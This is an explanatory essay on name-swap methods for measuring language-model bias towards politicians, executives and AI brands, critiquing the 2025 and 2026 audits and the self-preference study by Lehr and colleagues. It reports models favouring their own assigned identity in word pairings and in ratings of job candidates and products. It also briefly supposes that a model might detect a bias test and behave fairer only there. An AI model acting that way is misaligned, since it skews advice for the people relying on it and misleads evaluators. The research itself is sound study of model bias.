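*Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) is an early example of this test with famous people's names. The paper's toxicity classifier, which scores how abusive a comment is from 0 to 1, gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69. A sentiment model with a scale from −1 to 1 scored the same sentences −0.30 and −0.60, rating the Rihanna sentence as more negative.

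For the main test, the researchers took 1,000 online comments from each of four collections, all containing a pronoun such as "he" or "she". They replaced the pronoun with the names of controversial public figures and calculated:

name effect = average over comments of (score with the name − score with the pronoun)

In comments from Reddit, some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. The differences within a single comment were larger, with the highest- and lowest-scoring names typically 0.10 to 0.12 apart across the four collections. Of the comments that the model called toxic before or after the name was changed, it called between 10% and 40% toxic in only one version, depending on the cut-off.

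Prabhakaran and colleagues concede that a name can be part of what a sentence means. "He is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different sentiment scores. They argue that trends across many varied sentences still indicate bias. They also found that name effects tended to be larger in comments with lower toxicity scores (a correlation of −0.48), and suggest that a name matters more when the rest of the text gives fewer signals. Part of that correlation may come from the scale, since a comment that already scores close to 1 has little room to rise.

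Shwartz and colleagues ran a cleaner test on reading comprehension. They wrote 26 templates with slots for two names and checked whether swapping the names changed the model's prediction. Such a change is an error, because the text contains the answer. For five models trained on one question-answering dataset, the prediction changed in 7% to 16% of cases. For two models trained on another dataset, it changed in 2.5% of cases or fewer, perhaps because that dataset had many examples in which the names were interchangeable.

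### The same sentence with 1,319 names

The scores quoted earlier for Kennedy, Trump and Stalin, from the 2025 study by Elbouanani and colleagues, come from swapping names in fixed sentences. The researchers took 450 sentences from European news, split equally between positive, neutral and negative sentiment towards the person mentioned, and made a male and a female version of each. They inserted the names of 1,319 politicians in turn and asked seven models for the sentiment towards that person, in six languages (English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese). That makes 593,550 prompts for each model in each language, and nearly 25 million in all.

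To measure how much the label depends on the name, they used entropy, a standard measure of how mixed a set of answers is. If p is the share of names that received a given label for one sentence, then:

H = −(sum over the three labels of p × log p)

inconsistency = average of H over the 450 sentences

With logarithms to base 2, some possible results for one sentence are:

| Labels across all the names | H |
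|---|---|
| 100% neutral | 0 |
| 90% neutral, 10% negative | 0.47 |
| 50% neutral, 50% negative | 1 |
| A third each | 1.58 |

Entropy is the same whether the 10% of names with a negative label belong to the far right or the far left, and a model that always answered "neutral" would get a perfect score. The researchers therefore also report accuracy, and use average sentiment to compare politicians.

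Every model was inconsistent in every language. Average sentiment was higher for politicians of the left, centre-left and centre than for those of the right and far right. The gaps were wider in English, French and Spanish than in the other three languages, and wider in the large versions of Qwen and Llama than in the small ones. The people with the most extreme scores included Giovanni Falcone, an Italian judge who fought organised crime, at +0.14, and Heinrich Himmler at −0.55. "Bias" here therefore includes differences that hardly anyone would object to, such as a lower score for Himmler.

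One of the nine worked examples in the prompt had Marine Le Pen as the target of a sentence labelled negative, which could have affected the scores. Her score was among the lowest, at −0.28. However, she also scored near the bottom in the researchers' next study, where the examples had a placeholder instead of a name, so the example is unlikely to fully explain her low score.

### Replacing politicians with invented people

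The researchers then had GPT-4 invent a replacement for each politician's name, matched on gender, year of birth and country. This reduced the inconsistency and slightly improved accuracy in most cases, and the gaps between political groups largely disappeared. According to *Analyzing and reducing political bias in large language models*, a summary from the researchers' own institute, CEA-List, replacing the names can cut the bias in half without affecting performance.

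The scores of individual names shrank even more. Invented names ranged from −0.057 to +0.036, compared with −0.81 for Hitler and +0.14 for Falcone. Most of the extreme scores for real people must therefore come from what the models have learned about them, not from their gender or nationality.

Some differences remained. Women's names averaged +0.03 and men's −0.01, and Russian and other non-Western names tended to score lower. Three of the ten lowest-scoring names began with "Vladimir". An invented name can also belong to a real person. Boris Gromov, another of the ten, is the name of the Soviet general who commanded the withdrawal from Afghanistan and later governed the Moscow region. The researchers acknowledge that they could have checked the invented names for political associations. First names need checking as well as full ones, because the older models that Shwartz and colleagues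 tested readily linked "Donald" with Trump.

### The 2026 audit

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) is a much larger study that replaced the news sentences with artificial ones. GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences for each of 12 tasks, with an X where the name would go. The study tested 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the names of 984 politicians, 228 countries and territories, and 1,200 companies. The models received each sentence in English, Russian and Chinese, with four versions of the prompt.

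The total came to 1.9 billion data points. Of these, 784 million concern politicians, from 984 names, 4,150 sentences and 192 combinations of model, language and prompt. This makes the averages very precise, but there are still only 984 politicians, so the researchers averaged each politician's results into a single score before testing for statistical significance.

Politicians appeared in four tasks, each with its own labels and weights:

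| Task | Labels, with weights |
|---|---|
| Sentiment | positive (3), neutral (2), negative (1) |
| Leadership | excellent (4), good (3), bad (2), catastrophic (1) |
| Policy intent | public good (3), populism (2), lobbying (1) |
| Misconduct | minor lapse (3), conflict of interest (2), requires investigation (1) |

The researchers used the model's probability for each label, not just the label it wrote. The raw score for a name in a sentence is:

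s = sum over the labels of (weight × probability)

If a model gives Adams a 20% probability of "minor lapse", 50% of "conflict of interest" and 30% of "requires investigation", then s = 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.9. The next step compares this with the scores of all the other politicians in the same sentence:

standardised score = (s − average s for all names) / (standard deviation of s across all names)

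If the average is 1.8 and the standard deviation is 0.05, Adams gets +2. The researchers average these scores over the sentences in a task, then over the tasks.

The table below shows the main results for politicians. The last column is Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' mean scores divided by the standard deviation of scores within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

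| Comparison | Average scores | d |
|---|---|---|
| Left, centre-left and centre / right and far right | 0.040 / −0.052 | 0.96 |
| Women / men | 0.075 / −0.019 | 0.99 |
| Far right / everyone else, on policy intent | −0.131 / 0.017 | 0.73 |
| Far right / other alignments, on leadership | 0.017 / −0.003 | 0.33 |

The gap between women and men (0.094) is about as large as the gap between left and right (0.092). It was largest on leadership, where the ten highest-scoring politicians were all women, though women made up only about 20% of the list. The two gaps overlap a little, because women are 23% of the politicians on the left and 13% of those on the right. But that difference, multiplied by the gender gap, accounts for only about 0.01 of the political gap.

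Elbouanani and colleagues write that the political divide persists in all the tasks, but this doesn't fit the leadership result, where the far right came out slightly ahead. A general dislike of the far right is therefore a poor explanation for the results. The models may instead associate far-right politicians with populism and lobbying, but also with effective leadership.

The highest individual scores were for Jacinda Ardern (+0.55), the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny (+0.50) and Joe Biden (+0.37). The lowest were for Donald Trump (−0.87), Silvio Berlusconi (−0.63) and Le Pen (−0.52). An Italian court convicted Berlusconi of tax fraud, so a model with accurate information about his record could well interpret a sentence about undisclosed business ties more negatively when it names him.

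### Model size, tuning and prompt format

To compare types of model and prompt, the researchers averaged the absolute values of the scores. They don't give separate figures for politicians in this comparison.

| Comparison | Average size of score | d |
|---|---|---|
| Larger / smaller models | 0.105 / 0.076 | 0.29 |
| Prompts with / without worked examples | 0.092 / 0.074 | 0.18 |
| Numbers / words as labels | 0.088 / 0.076 | 0.14 |
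| Base / instruction-tuned models | 0.432 / 0.346 | 0.09 |

Instruction-tuned models, like the chat versions discussed earlier, have had further training to follow instructions. The audit's least secure conclusion is that this training reduces bias. The researchers' scale classes any d below 0.2 as negligible. They also give the same two averages, 0.346 and 0.432, for how much scores vary between languages, which is a different quantity, so one pair may be a copying error. In one sentence, contrary to their conclusion, they describe the base models' scores as the smaller ones. In the charts for individual models, the tuned versions of Llama 3 70B and two Qwen3 models do lie closer to zero than their base versions, but Bladon and Bent found the opposite for an earlier Qwen model's preference for China.

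The effect of model size has better support because the 2025 study also found it, using a different measure. Prompt format made little difference, and none of the changes reversed the direction of the results. English prompts produced larger scores (0.203) than Russian (0.088) or Chinese (0.085) prompts.

### What standardising hides

Standardising scores within each sentence can make a trivial spread look the same as an enormous one. Suppose raw scores can run from 0 to 1, and three politicians get 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14 for one sentence. Their average is 0.12 and their standard deviation is 0.0163, so the standardised scores are about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If they get 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for another sentence, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.327, but the standardised scores are again about −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

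Standardising is a particular problem for a name swap because it enlarges shifts most in the sentences where the name has the least effect. If the name shifts a sentence's score only in the third decimal place, dividing by the tiny standard deviation makes that shift count as much as one from a sentence where the name determines the score. Averaging over 1,000 sentences cancels out random shifts, but not tiny shifts that always go the same way. Trump's −0.87 therefore shows that his name lowered the score consistently, but not by how much. A forced pairing score has the same limitation.

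The same problem affects the comparisons between models, because the researchers calculated the standard deviation separately for each model, language and prompt. A large model could therefore get bigger scores than a small one because it ranks the politicians more consistently from sentence to sentence, even if changing the name changes its probabilities less.

Standardised scores also depend on the comparison set, as the election scores did. If Adams, Brook and Clark have raw scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, Adams is average and gets a standardised score of 0. If a dictator with a raw score of 0.1 replaces Clark, Adams's standardised score rises to +1.22 without any change in how the model treats him. The audit's 984 politicians came from a sampling method that balanced political alignments and countries, so a score of zero means average for that list, not neutral.

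Even a large d can come from a small gap. A gap of 0.092 with a d of 0.96 implies that politicians' overall scores typically differ from the average by only about 0.1. The gap is large compared with those differences, but it is less than a tenth of the spread between names in a typical sentence, and that spread may be tiny.

How often the name changes the label is a better guide to the effect's practical size. The audit doesn't focus on this, but it reports F1, which measures how well the models' labels match the intended ones on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 was close to the average for most politicians, but 0.03 below it for Navalny, who had the second-highest score of all. Politicians with strongly positive or strongly negative scores tended to have slightly lower F1 than others, as one would expect if a good or bad reputation sometimes overrides the text.

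### Artificial sentences and real ones

Artificial sentences are useful only if models treat them like real ones. To check this, the researchers took texts from four existing collections: 500 sentences from European news, 593 political tweets, 383 passages of financial news and 1,200 fact-checked statements. They replaced the person or organisation in each text with a placeholder, had GPT-5.1 write artificial sentences for the same tasks, and calculated each person's and organisation's scores on both sets.

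The two sets of scores agreed closely for seven models in three languages. For politicians, the correlation ranged from 0.70 to 0.98 in the news sentences and from 0.59 to 0.95 in the tweets. The lowest correlation, 0.57, was in the fact-checked statements, where the names were of news sources.

However, GPT-5.1 had first edited the real texts to remove details such as gender, geography or a specific policy. The comparison is therefore partly between sentences GPT-5.1 wrote and sentences it edited, and the details it removed might have limited the influence of a name. The correlation could also still be 0.98 if names moved the probabilities ten times as much in artificial sentences as in real ones. The check supports using artificial sentences to rank politicians, but it doesn't establish how much a name matters in an ordinary news article, or whether the ranking reflects bias.

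### Whether the text settles the answer

Elbouanani and colleagues define bias as a change in the answer when the text already determines the correct label. GPT-5.1 wrote each sentence to fit a given label, but a reader might not choose the same one. In one example from the leadership task, a politician spends an afternoon with residents at a town hall, listens carefully and proposes workable solutions, which could be "good" or "excellent". An example from the misconduct task is about undisclosed ties to firms affected by a policy. The intended label is "conflict of interest", but "requires investigation" seems at least as sensible.

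The models' results suggest that many sentences are ambiguous in this way. Average F1 was 0.837 for policy intent and 0.766 for sentiment, but 0.552 for misconduct and 0.471 for leadership. Weak models could partly explain the low scores, but the models did much better on tasks with clearer boundaries between the labels, so ambiguity probably contributes too.

The news sentences in the 2025 study have labels from people, which allows a more direct check. They come from *MAD-TSC*, a collection by Dufraisse, Popescu and colleagues (2023), in which each example was labelled by three of the 21 volunteers. Agreement was 0.58 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.67 after the researchers dropped the examples with the most disagreement. The researchers note that the sentiment often depends on parts of the article that the volunteers couldn't see. News headlines are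 even harder to label, and *LLMs for Targeted Sentiment in News Headlines* (2024) lists agreement between 0.30 and 0.46 for Croatian, Polish and English headlines.

The volunteers also read the sentences with the original names in place. If they rated a sentence about Berlusconi as negative partly because it was about him, the "correct" label already reflects his reputation, and a model could score lower for rating the same sentence more positively with another name.

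Most name effects seem either to be too small to change a label or to occur in sentences where no label is clearly right. If names often made models mislabel clear sentences, removing the names should make the models noticeably more accurate. But in the 2025 study, replacing names with invented ones improved accuracy only slightly, and in the 2026 audit, replacing them with a plain X made no significant difference to performance. This evidence isn't conclusive, because invented names have effects of their own and an X may make a sentence harder to read.

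### Sentences that don't suit every person

Changing a name can also make a sentence false or absurd. In the 2025 study, the researchers used a decision diagram to remove such sentences. They rejected one about Angela Merkel negotiating a coalition with Germany's Social Democrats, because politicians from other countries couldn't form that coalition. They also rejected one that called Christine Lagarde the director of the International Monetary Fund.

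Some of the sentences they accepted are hardly more general. In one, somebody recommends closer ties between Mussolini and Hitler, and Mussolini is the name to replace. If the new name is Jacinda Ardern, who was born in 1980, the sentence describes something impossible. If it is Hitler, who was also on the list, the sentence recommends closer ties between Hitler and himself. Another sentence criticises José Manuel Barroso, then president of the European Commission, for damaging the EU's reputation by agreeing to meet the dictator of Uzbekistan. That sentence works for other European leaders but not for a Brazilian senator, whose meetings have little effect on the EU's reputation.

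When a politician's name doesn't fit a sentence, the model's answer may reflect the mismatch more than favour. Sentences from European news between 2009 and 2013 suit European heads of government best, so politicians from other places and periods will more often appear in odd sentences. The artificial sentences of 2026 avoid most of this problem because GPT-5.1 was instructed to leave out real countries and events. A researcher could have people rate how plausible each sentence is with each type of politician, then drop the sentences with uneven ratings.

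*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) deals with a similar problem for words that describe social groups. People often use "That's so gay" as an insult but not "That's so straight", so a toxicity model shouldn't have to score them equally. The paper calls such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and recommends leaving them out of the test.

### Background knowledge as evidence

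When a sentence is ambiguous, a careful human reader also uses what they know about the person. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) compared people and models on this, using political parties instead of politicians. It repeated an earlier experiment in which ten people judged whether 200 statements from Austrian election manifestos were positive, negative or neutral about immigration. Only the party label changed, naming the Greens, the centre-left Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party, the far-right Freedom Party or no party.

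The human coders judged statements more positively when they carried the Green label and more negatively when they carried the Freedom Party label, but the two centrist labels had no clear effect. All four labels shifted the answers of four GPT and Llama models in the expected directions. In comparable statistical models, the Green label raised the probability of a "positive" answer by 22 percentage points for people and by about 46 for the language models. The difference between people and language models is less certain for the People's Party label, because the human estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the models'.

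One of the statements was "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". This probably means easier entry if it comes from the Greens and the reverse if it comes from the Freedom Party. Whether a coder should use the party label depends on the instructions. Ignoring it would make the answers worse if the task is to work out what the party wants, but using it is an error if the task is to code the wording alone.

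Simple probability shows how large a reasonable effect could be. A reader who wants to know whether the writer of a sentence approves of the politician can combine two things:

odds of approval = odds from background knowledge × strength of the text

Suppose two thirds of what people write about Adams is favourable (odds of 2 to 1), and one third of what they write about Brook is favourable (odds of 1 to 2). An ambiguous sentence is equally likely to come from an admirer or a critic, so its strength is 1. A clearly favourable sentence is 100 times as likely to come from an admirer as from a critic, so its strength is 100.

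| | Probability of approval: Adams | Probability of approval: Brook | Name effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous sentence | 67% | 33% | 33 points |
| Clear sentence | 99.5% | 98.0% | 1.5 points |

An ideal reader would therefore show a large name effect in the ambiguous sentence and almost none in the clear one. This is consistent with Prabhakaran and colleagues' finding that effects were larger in comments with fewer signs of toxicity. Standardising would make the two rows look equally important.

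The argument doesn't justify every name effect. It applies best to sentiment, because a person's reputation is real evidence of what writers are likely to think of them. It applies less well to questions about how serious an act is, since the same undisclosed payment should normally get the same answer for Adams and Brook. A model can also give background knowledge too much weight or rely on false background. To detect this, a researcher could first show people the sentences with the name blanked out and identify those on which nearly everyone agrees. If changing the name changed the model's label for one of these, the change would be hard to defend. For the other sentences, people could judge the same swapped versions, as the Austrian coders did, to show whether the model relies on names more than human readers do.

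Elbouanani and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They call name effects a form of hallucination driven by prior associations, but caution that the scores may reflect something like world knowledge rather than unfairness.

### What each control removes

Swapping one real politician's name for another keeps the wording and topic fixed but changes everything associated with the name. Other kinds of replacement remove different sets of these associations.

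| Replacement | What it removes or holds equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Another real politician | Wording, topic and the facts in the text | Reputation, salience, party, gender, nationality, name frequency, and how well the sentence fits |
| A real politician matched on exposure and rank | Also most differences in how much the model has read about each person | Reputation, party, and any salience that comes from later training |
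| An invented name of the same gender, age and country | The person's reputation, record and salience, if the name really is unknown | Associations of the first name or surname, and the rarity of the full name |
| A placeholder such as X | Everything specific to a name, including gender and nationality | The strangeness of the sentence |

Replacing a real name with an invented one removes both the person's reputation and the name's salience, so the test can't separate their effects. If the score rises when an invented name replaces Brook's, the model may have learned bad things about Brook, but the size of the rise also depends on how readily the name evokes them. Two politicians with equally bad reputations could have very different name effects if the model can identify one from the name alone but can barely identify the other.

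A researcher would need politicians who differ in each respect separately. Suppose the name effects, compared with invented names, came out like this:

| | Good reputation | Bad reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Readily recognised | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| Barely recognised | +0.10 | −0.10 |

In this example, reputation determines the direction of the effect and salience determines its size. Swapping a famous politician with a good reputation for an obscure one with a bad reputation would produce a difference of 0.50, but the researcher couldn't tell from that number how much came from reputation and how much from salience. The researcher would also have to measure recognition, for instance by asking the model to identify each politician from the name, and measure reputation using sources outside the model.

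For obscure politicians, the name effect may have little to do with the person. When the 2026 audit compared politicians by the full pattern of answers for each, the most similar pairs mostly shared a first name, such as Piotr Zgorzelski and Piotr Grzymowicz, or Rafael Palacios and Rafael Aguilar. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that when a model has little information about someone, its answers reflect associations with the name. A low score for Brook could then reflect those associations rather than Brook's reputation or salience.

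## Whether scores hold in other settings and predict decisions

Besides swapping names in a fixed text, a researcher can keep the names and the question fixed and change the setting: whether the model is reached through a website or a programming interface, which system prompt it gets, or whether it reasons before it answers. If Adams scores higher than Brook in every setting, the gap looks like a stable disposition of the model, but if the gap appears in only some settings, the score describes a reaction to the setting in which it was measured. Even a stable score may be a poor predictor of what the model does when someone asks it to write a speech or assess a job applicant. How well a score predicts such behaviour is called its predictive validity.

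### One task, two ways in

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) tested the effect of setting unusually thoroughly, using names that included those of three company chiefs. They gave models the forced pairing task with eight good words, such as "love", "peace" and "smart", and eight bad ones, such as "hate", "war" and "dumb". They first used the names of competing models (GPT, Gemini and Claude). The score is the percentage of words placed in favour of the tested model's own name, so 50% is an even split.

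On the companies' public websites, all three models strongly favoured themselves. Across 80 queries for each pair of names, the score ranged from 86.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash against Claude to 98.4% for GPT-4o against Gemini.

The researchers then gave GPT-4o the same task through its application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to access the model. In 240 queries for each pair, GPT-4o scored 51.3% against Claude and 52.7% against Gemini, neither significantly different from an even split.

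Nearly every answer was lopsided, even though the average was near 50%. When GPT was compared with Claude, 120 answers favoured GPT, 118 favoured Claude and two were tied. Since each name came first in half the queries, a model that always favoured the first name would produce this pattern, though other causes would fit too.

Lehr and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the system prompt. OpenAI's instructions on the website begin by telling the model that it is ChatGPT, while the API queries had no system prompt. When the researchers asked GPT-4o through the API which version of Claude it was, it routinely answered that it was based on Claude 2.0, but on the website it corrected the false premise every time.

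### Assigned identities and an invented model

To test this explanation, the researchers added one line to the API queries, such as "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI". Other queries named a rival instead. They also invented a model called Kingo, made by a fictitious company, Ramp AI.

| Tested model and comparison | Score with its true identity | Score with the other identity |
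|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: GPT over Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o: GPT over Claude | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o: GPT over Kingo | 92.3% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over Claude | 89.5% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Gemini over Kingo | 91.5% | 5.5% |

One sentence restored the preference, and a different sentence reversed it in most cases. The Kingo result is the most useful for studying named people. Kingo is an invented model with no mentions in the training text, yet it received almost all the good words when the system prompt gave the tested model that name. A near-perfect association score can therefore arise without any learned opinion of the thing named.

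In January 2026 the researchers repeated the test on four open models, from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families. All four favoured their own names when the prompt identified them correctly, and the preference fell sharply when the prompt identified them as a rival. DeepSeek v3.2 still leaned towards its own name when the prompt called it Mistral (60.6%), but the other three favoured the rival's name.

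The researchers used lines such as "You are not ChatGPT" to test whether mentioning a name in the system prompt was enough to make it a more likely answer. If it were, the negative line should have helped GPT as much as the positive version did, but it never came close. In two of three wordings, GPT-4o favoured GPT less after "You are not ChatGPT" than after "You are not Gemini Flash". The third wording gave a small difference in the other direction.

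It is harder to tell whether the model was just playing the role assigned to it. Lehr and colleagues argue that it wasn't, because an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased" lowered GPT-4o's score against Gemini only to 83.5% and left Gemini's almost unchanged. But a task that demands one of two names after "hate" offers few ways to be neutral, and GPT-4o did decline more often under that instruction. They also cite a version of the test that used pronouns instead of names. With no system prompt, both models gave most of the good words to "me", "we" and similar words, and most of the bad ones to words such as "they" and "other". That could reflect a preference for the self, as the researchers suggest, or how people use those pronouns in ordinary English.

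For a test on politicians, the sensitivity matters more than its explanation. A party's campaign assistant might well have a system prompt that names Adams, so a score from ChatGPT's website may not apply to it.

It is not clear whether researchers should test models through an API or in the public product. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends APIs for checking reliability, because websites usually don't let researchers fix the model version or its settings. But Lehr and colleagues warn that API results may not describe what the public sees. A reasonable compromise is to use the API with the product's system prompt, then repeat a smaller sample on the product itself.

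The identity problem may be smaller in newer models. Without a system prompt, four reasoning models tested through their APIs, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, gave the right model family in 314 of 320 answers.

### Altman, Pichai and Amodei

The researchers next replaced the model names with company names, and then with the names of the companies' chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In the system prompt, they again identified the tested model either correctly or as the rival in the comparison.

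| Tested model and comparison | True identity | Rival's identity | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Google | 97.9% | 10.0% | 87.9 |
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Anthropic | 90.7% | 7.9% | 82.8 |
| GPT-4o: Altman over Pichai | 38.0% | 9.0% | 29.0 |
| GPT-4o: Altman over Amodei | 80.2% | 66.5% | 13.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over OpenAI | 85.2% | 44.0% | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over Anthropic | 74.0% | 13.3% | 60.7 |
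| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Pichai over Altman | 96.3% | 94.9% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Pichai over Amodei | 97.3% | 95.9% | 1.4 |

Changing the identity given in the system prompt affected the chief executives' scores much less than the companies'. GPT-4o favoured Pichai over Altman even when told it was ChatGPT. Gemini favoured Pichai so heavily under a rival's identity that its true identity could hardly add anything, and the difference between identities in its preference for Pichai over Amodei wasn't statistically significant. The models seem to have learned something about these three people that one line in a system prompt didn't override.

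GPT-4o's figures are less certain than Gemini's because many of its answers are missing. For Altman against Pichai, it gave 193 usable answers out of 240 when answering as ChatGPT and 155 out of 240 when answering as Gemini. Depending on the missing answers, Altman's score could be anywhere from 31% to 50% under the ChatGPT identity and from 6% to 41% under the Gemini identity. Because these ranges overlap, selective refusal could in principle explain the whole identity effect for this pair, though the missing answers would have to be very different from the rest.

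Lehr and colleagues suggest that familiarity anchored the scores, because Altman and Pichai are more widely known than Amodei, who ranked last. They inferred this from the ranking and didn't vary how familiar the CEOs were. With only three people, any unrelated characteristic has a one-in-six chance of producing the same order.

Familiarity also doesn't obviously explain why Pichai scored higher than Altman. Coverage of Altman's brief removal by OpenAI's board in 2023 might have lowered his score while making him better known. The difference could come from reputation, how often the names appear, or how the models split them into tokens, and the design can't separate these explanations. The word list also includes words like "war" and "agony", which don't describe people as "smart" and "dumb" do, so it is hard to say what a model's writing Amodei's name after one of them shows about how it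 rates him.

A better test would compare the scores of dozens of chief executives with how often each appears in the training text, at least for models whose training text is public. An easier test would extend the Kingo experiment, which used an invented model and company but no invented chief executive. A system prompt could name an invented chief executive as the head of Ramp AI. If the model then assigned the positive words to him over Pichai, unfamiliarity could not be much of an obstacle to a good score.

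### Why an effect size can reach 47

The paper's most startling numbers are its effect sizes. Cohen's d, for which 0.8 counts as large, goes up to 46.6 in size in the main results and 55.8 in the supplement. Here d measures how far the average score is from an even split:

d = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the score across repeated answers)

The standard deviation usually describes how much people differ from one another in a human study, but here it describes how much one model's answers differ across 240 nearly identical prompts. Language models often repeat themselves nearly word for word, so this standard deviation, which is the denominator of the fraction, can be tiny.

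Gemini's scores for Pichai show what this does:

| Comparison | Average score | Standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pichai over Amodei | 0.973 | 0.108 | 4.4 |
| Pichai over Altman | 0.963 | 0.044 | 10.5 |

Gemini favoured Pichai slightly more against Amodei, yet d is less than half as large, because those answers varied more.

The effect size (d) of 46.6 comes from a version in which GPT-4o, under Claude's identity, paired GPT and Claude with six words such as "me" and "mine" and six such as "they" and "theirs", rather than with good and bad words. The reported average and d match a set of 240 answers in which four answers each had one of the twelve words on the unexpected side. With two such answers, d would have been about 66, and with one, about 93. With none, the standard deviation would be zero and d undefined, as happened in several of the supplementary tests. A change in three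 words out of 2,880 can double the effect size without any meaningful change in what the model does.

Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, would tend to have the same effect. Lin therefore recommends interpreting effect sizes cautiously and treating repeated answers from one model as a cluster instead of as independent participants. Two hundred and forty answers from GPT-4o to one prompt provide a lot of evidence about how it responds to that prompt, but none about how other models behave.

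Variation between prompts is more informative. The researchers reworded the instructions in three ways and, separately, replaced the word lists with terms such as "accurate" and "unreliable". Across these versions, GPT-4o's preference for GPT over Gemini ranged from 84.6% to 99.4%. These results support a consistent preference under that identity, but forced pairing scores don't measure how strong a preference is.

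### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can also change an association score. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* compared scores with and without this reasoning on 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, with 50 runs for each. The scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 is an even split.

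| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Of the two large drops, Claude's comes from the cleaner comparison, because the researchers only switched a setting. For GPT, they had to compare two models, which may differ in other ways. Llama had no such setting, so they told it to reason step by step, which may be a weaker treatment.

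To test whether reasoning weakens word associations in general, the researchers ran a second experiment with neutral words, such as "restore" and "cause", that tend to appear near positive or negative words. Reasoning produced no similar reduction in these associations. The drop therefore seems specific to social stereotypes, which fits the idea that reasoning gives a model more chance to recognise a sensitive topic and apply what it learned from human feedback.

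A low score could therefore mean two things. The model's reasoning may also lead to fair answers in ordinary work, in which case the score is a good guide to how it behaves there. Or the model may detect that the word-pairing task is a test of prejudice, and still favour one group when the topic is less obvious. To tell which is true, researchers need more than the scores. They have to measure what the same model does in another task, with and without reasoning.

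For politicians, the direction of the effect isn't predictable. Reasoning might lead a model to split the words evenly between Adams and Brook to avoid taking sides, or to assign "corrupt" to Brook more consistently than before because Brook was convicted. The second change would raise the score and could make it more accurate.

### From word pairs to job candidates

Lehr and colleagues did go on to decisions, though not decisions about people like Altman. They wrote three requests for advice:

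- An executive wants an assessment of a job candidate who praises one AI model and calls another overrated.
- A software firm is considering a security product built on one model instead of its competitor.
- A hospital wants to know how safe a medical chatbot is, given the model that powers it.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered on scales from 1 to 7. The researchers varied which model the text favoured and which identity the system prompt assigned, and collected 240 answers in each condition, 11,520 in all. The models rated one candidate or product at a time rather than comparing the two versions side by side.

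In 20 of 24 comparisons, the ratings were significantly higher for the option that matched the assigned identity. This is a clear fault, because giving the adviser a different name in the system prompt changes nothing about the candidate or chatbot being rated.

The gaps were mostly small. When assigned the identity of ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated the candidate who praised GPT at 5.17 and the one who praised Gemini at 4.98. The researchers point out that models use only a narrow part of such scales. They calculate that if one rating were drawn at random for each option and the higher one chosen, the option matching the assigned identity would win about 66% of the time. That matters when two candidates are otherwise equal, but a gap of 0.18 would seldom outweigh a real difference in experience.

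The design shows that identity affects both word pairs and ratings. It doesn't directly test whether the word scores predict the ratings, but the published averages allow a rough check. In the table below, a rating gap is the average rating for the option linked to the tested model minus the average for the option linked to its rival, averaged over the three requests.

| Tested model and rival | Word score, true identity | Rating gap, true identity | Fall in word score under rival's identity | Fall in rating gap under rival's identity |
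|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini | 94.3% | 0.15 | 94.1 points | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o, Claude | 91.2% | 0.19 | 90.8 points | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude | 89.5% | −0.02 | 77.7 points | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT | 98.9% | 0.01 | 43.3 points | 0.19 |

The word score predicts ratings poorly. Gemini's word score showed the strongest preference of the four for its own name over GPT, but its ratings showed almost no preference. When paired with Claude, Gemini gave its own name most of the good words but rated the Claude-powered medical chatbot as safer.

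Changes in the score were a better predictor than the score itself. The assigned identity changed the ratings most where it changed the word pairs most, and least where it changed them least. Four rows can't establish a rule, and two of the models' rating changes are nearly tied. But the pattern is plausible, because a rating depends on many things besides the model's identity, including what the model has learned about Claude's safety, and subtracting one condition from the other removes most of their influence. If this also holds for politicians, a name effect measured under controlled conditions may predict behaviour better than a single association score.

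### Evidence that scores predict behaviour

The most favourable results come from tests on ordinary words. Lin cites an experiment by Ma and colleagues (2025) that adapted the Implicit Association Test to measure a model's sentiment towards neutral words. The scores had a correlation above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the model later generated.

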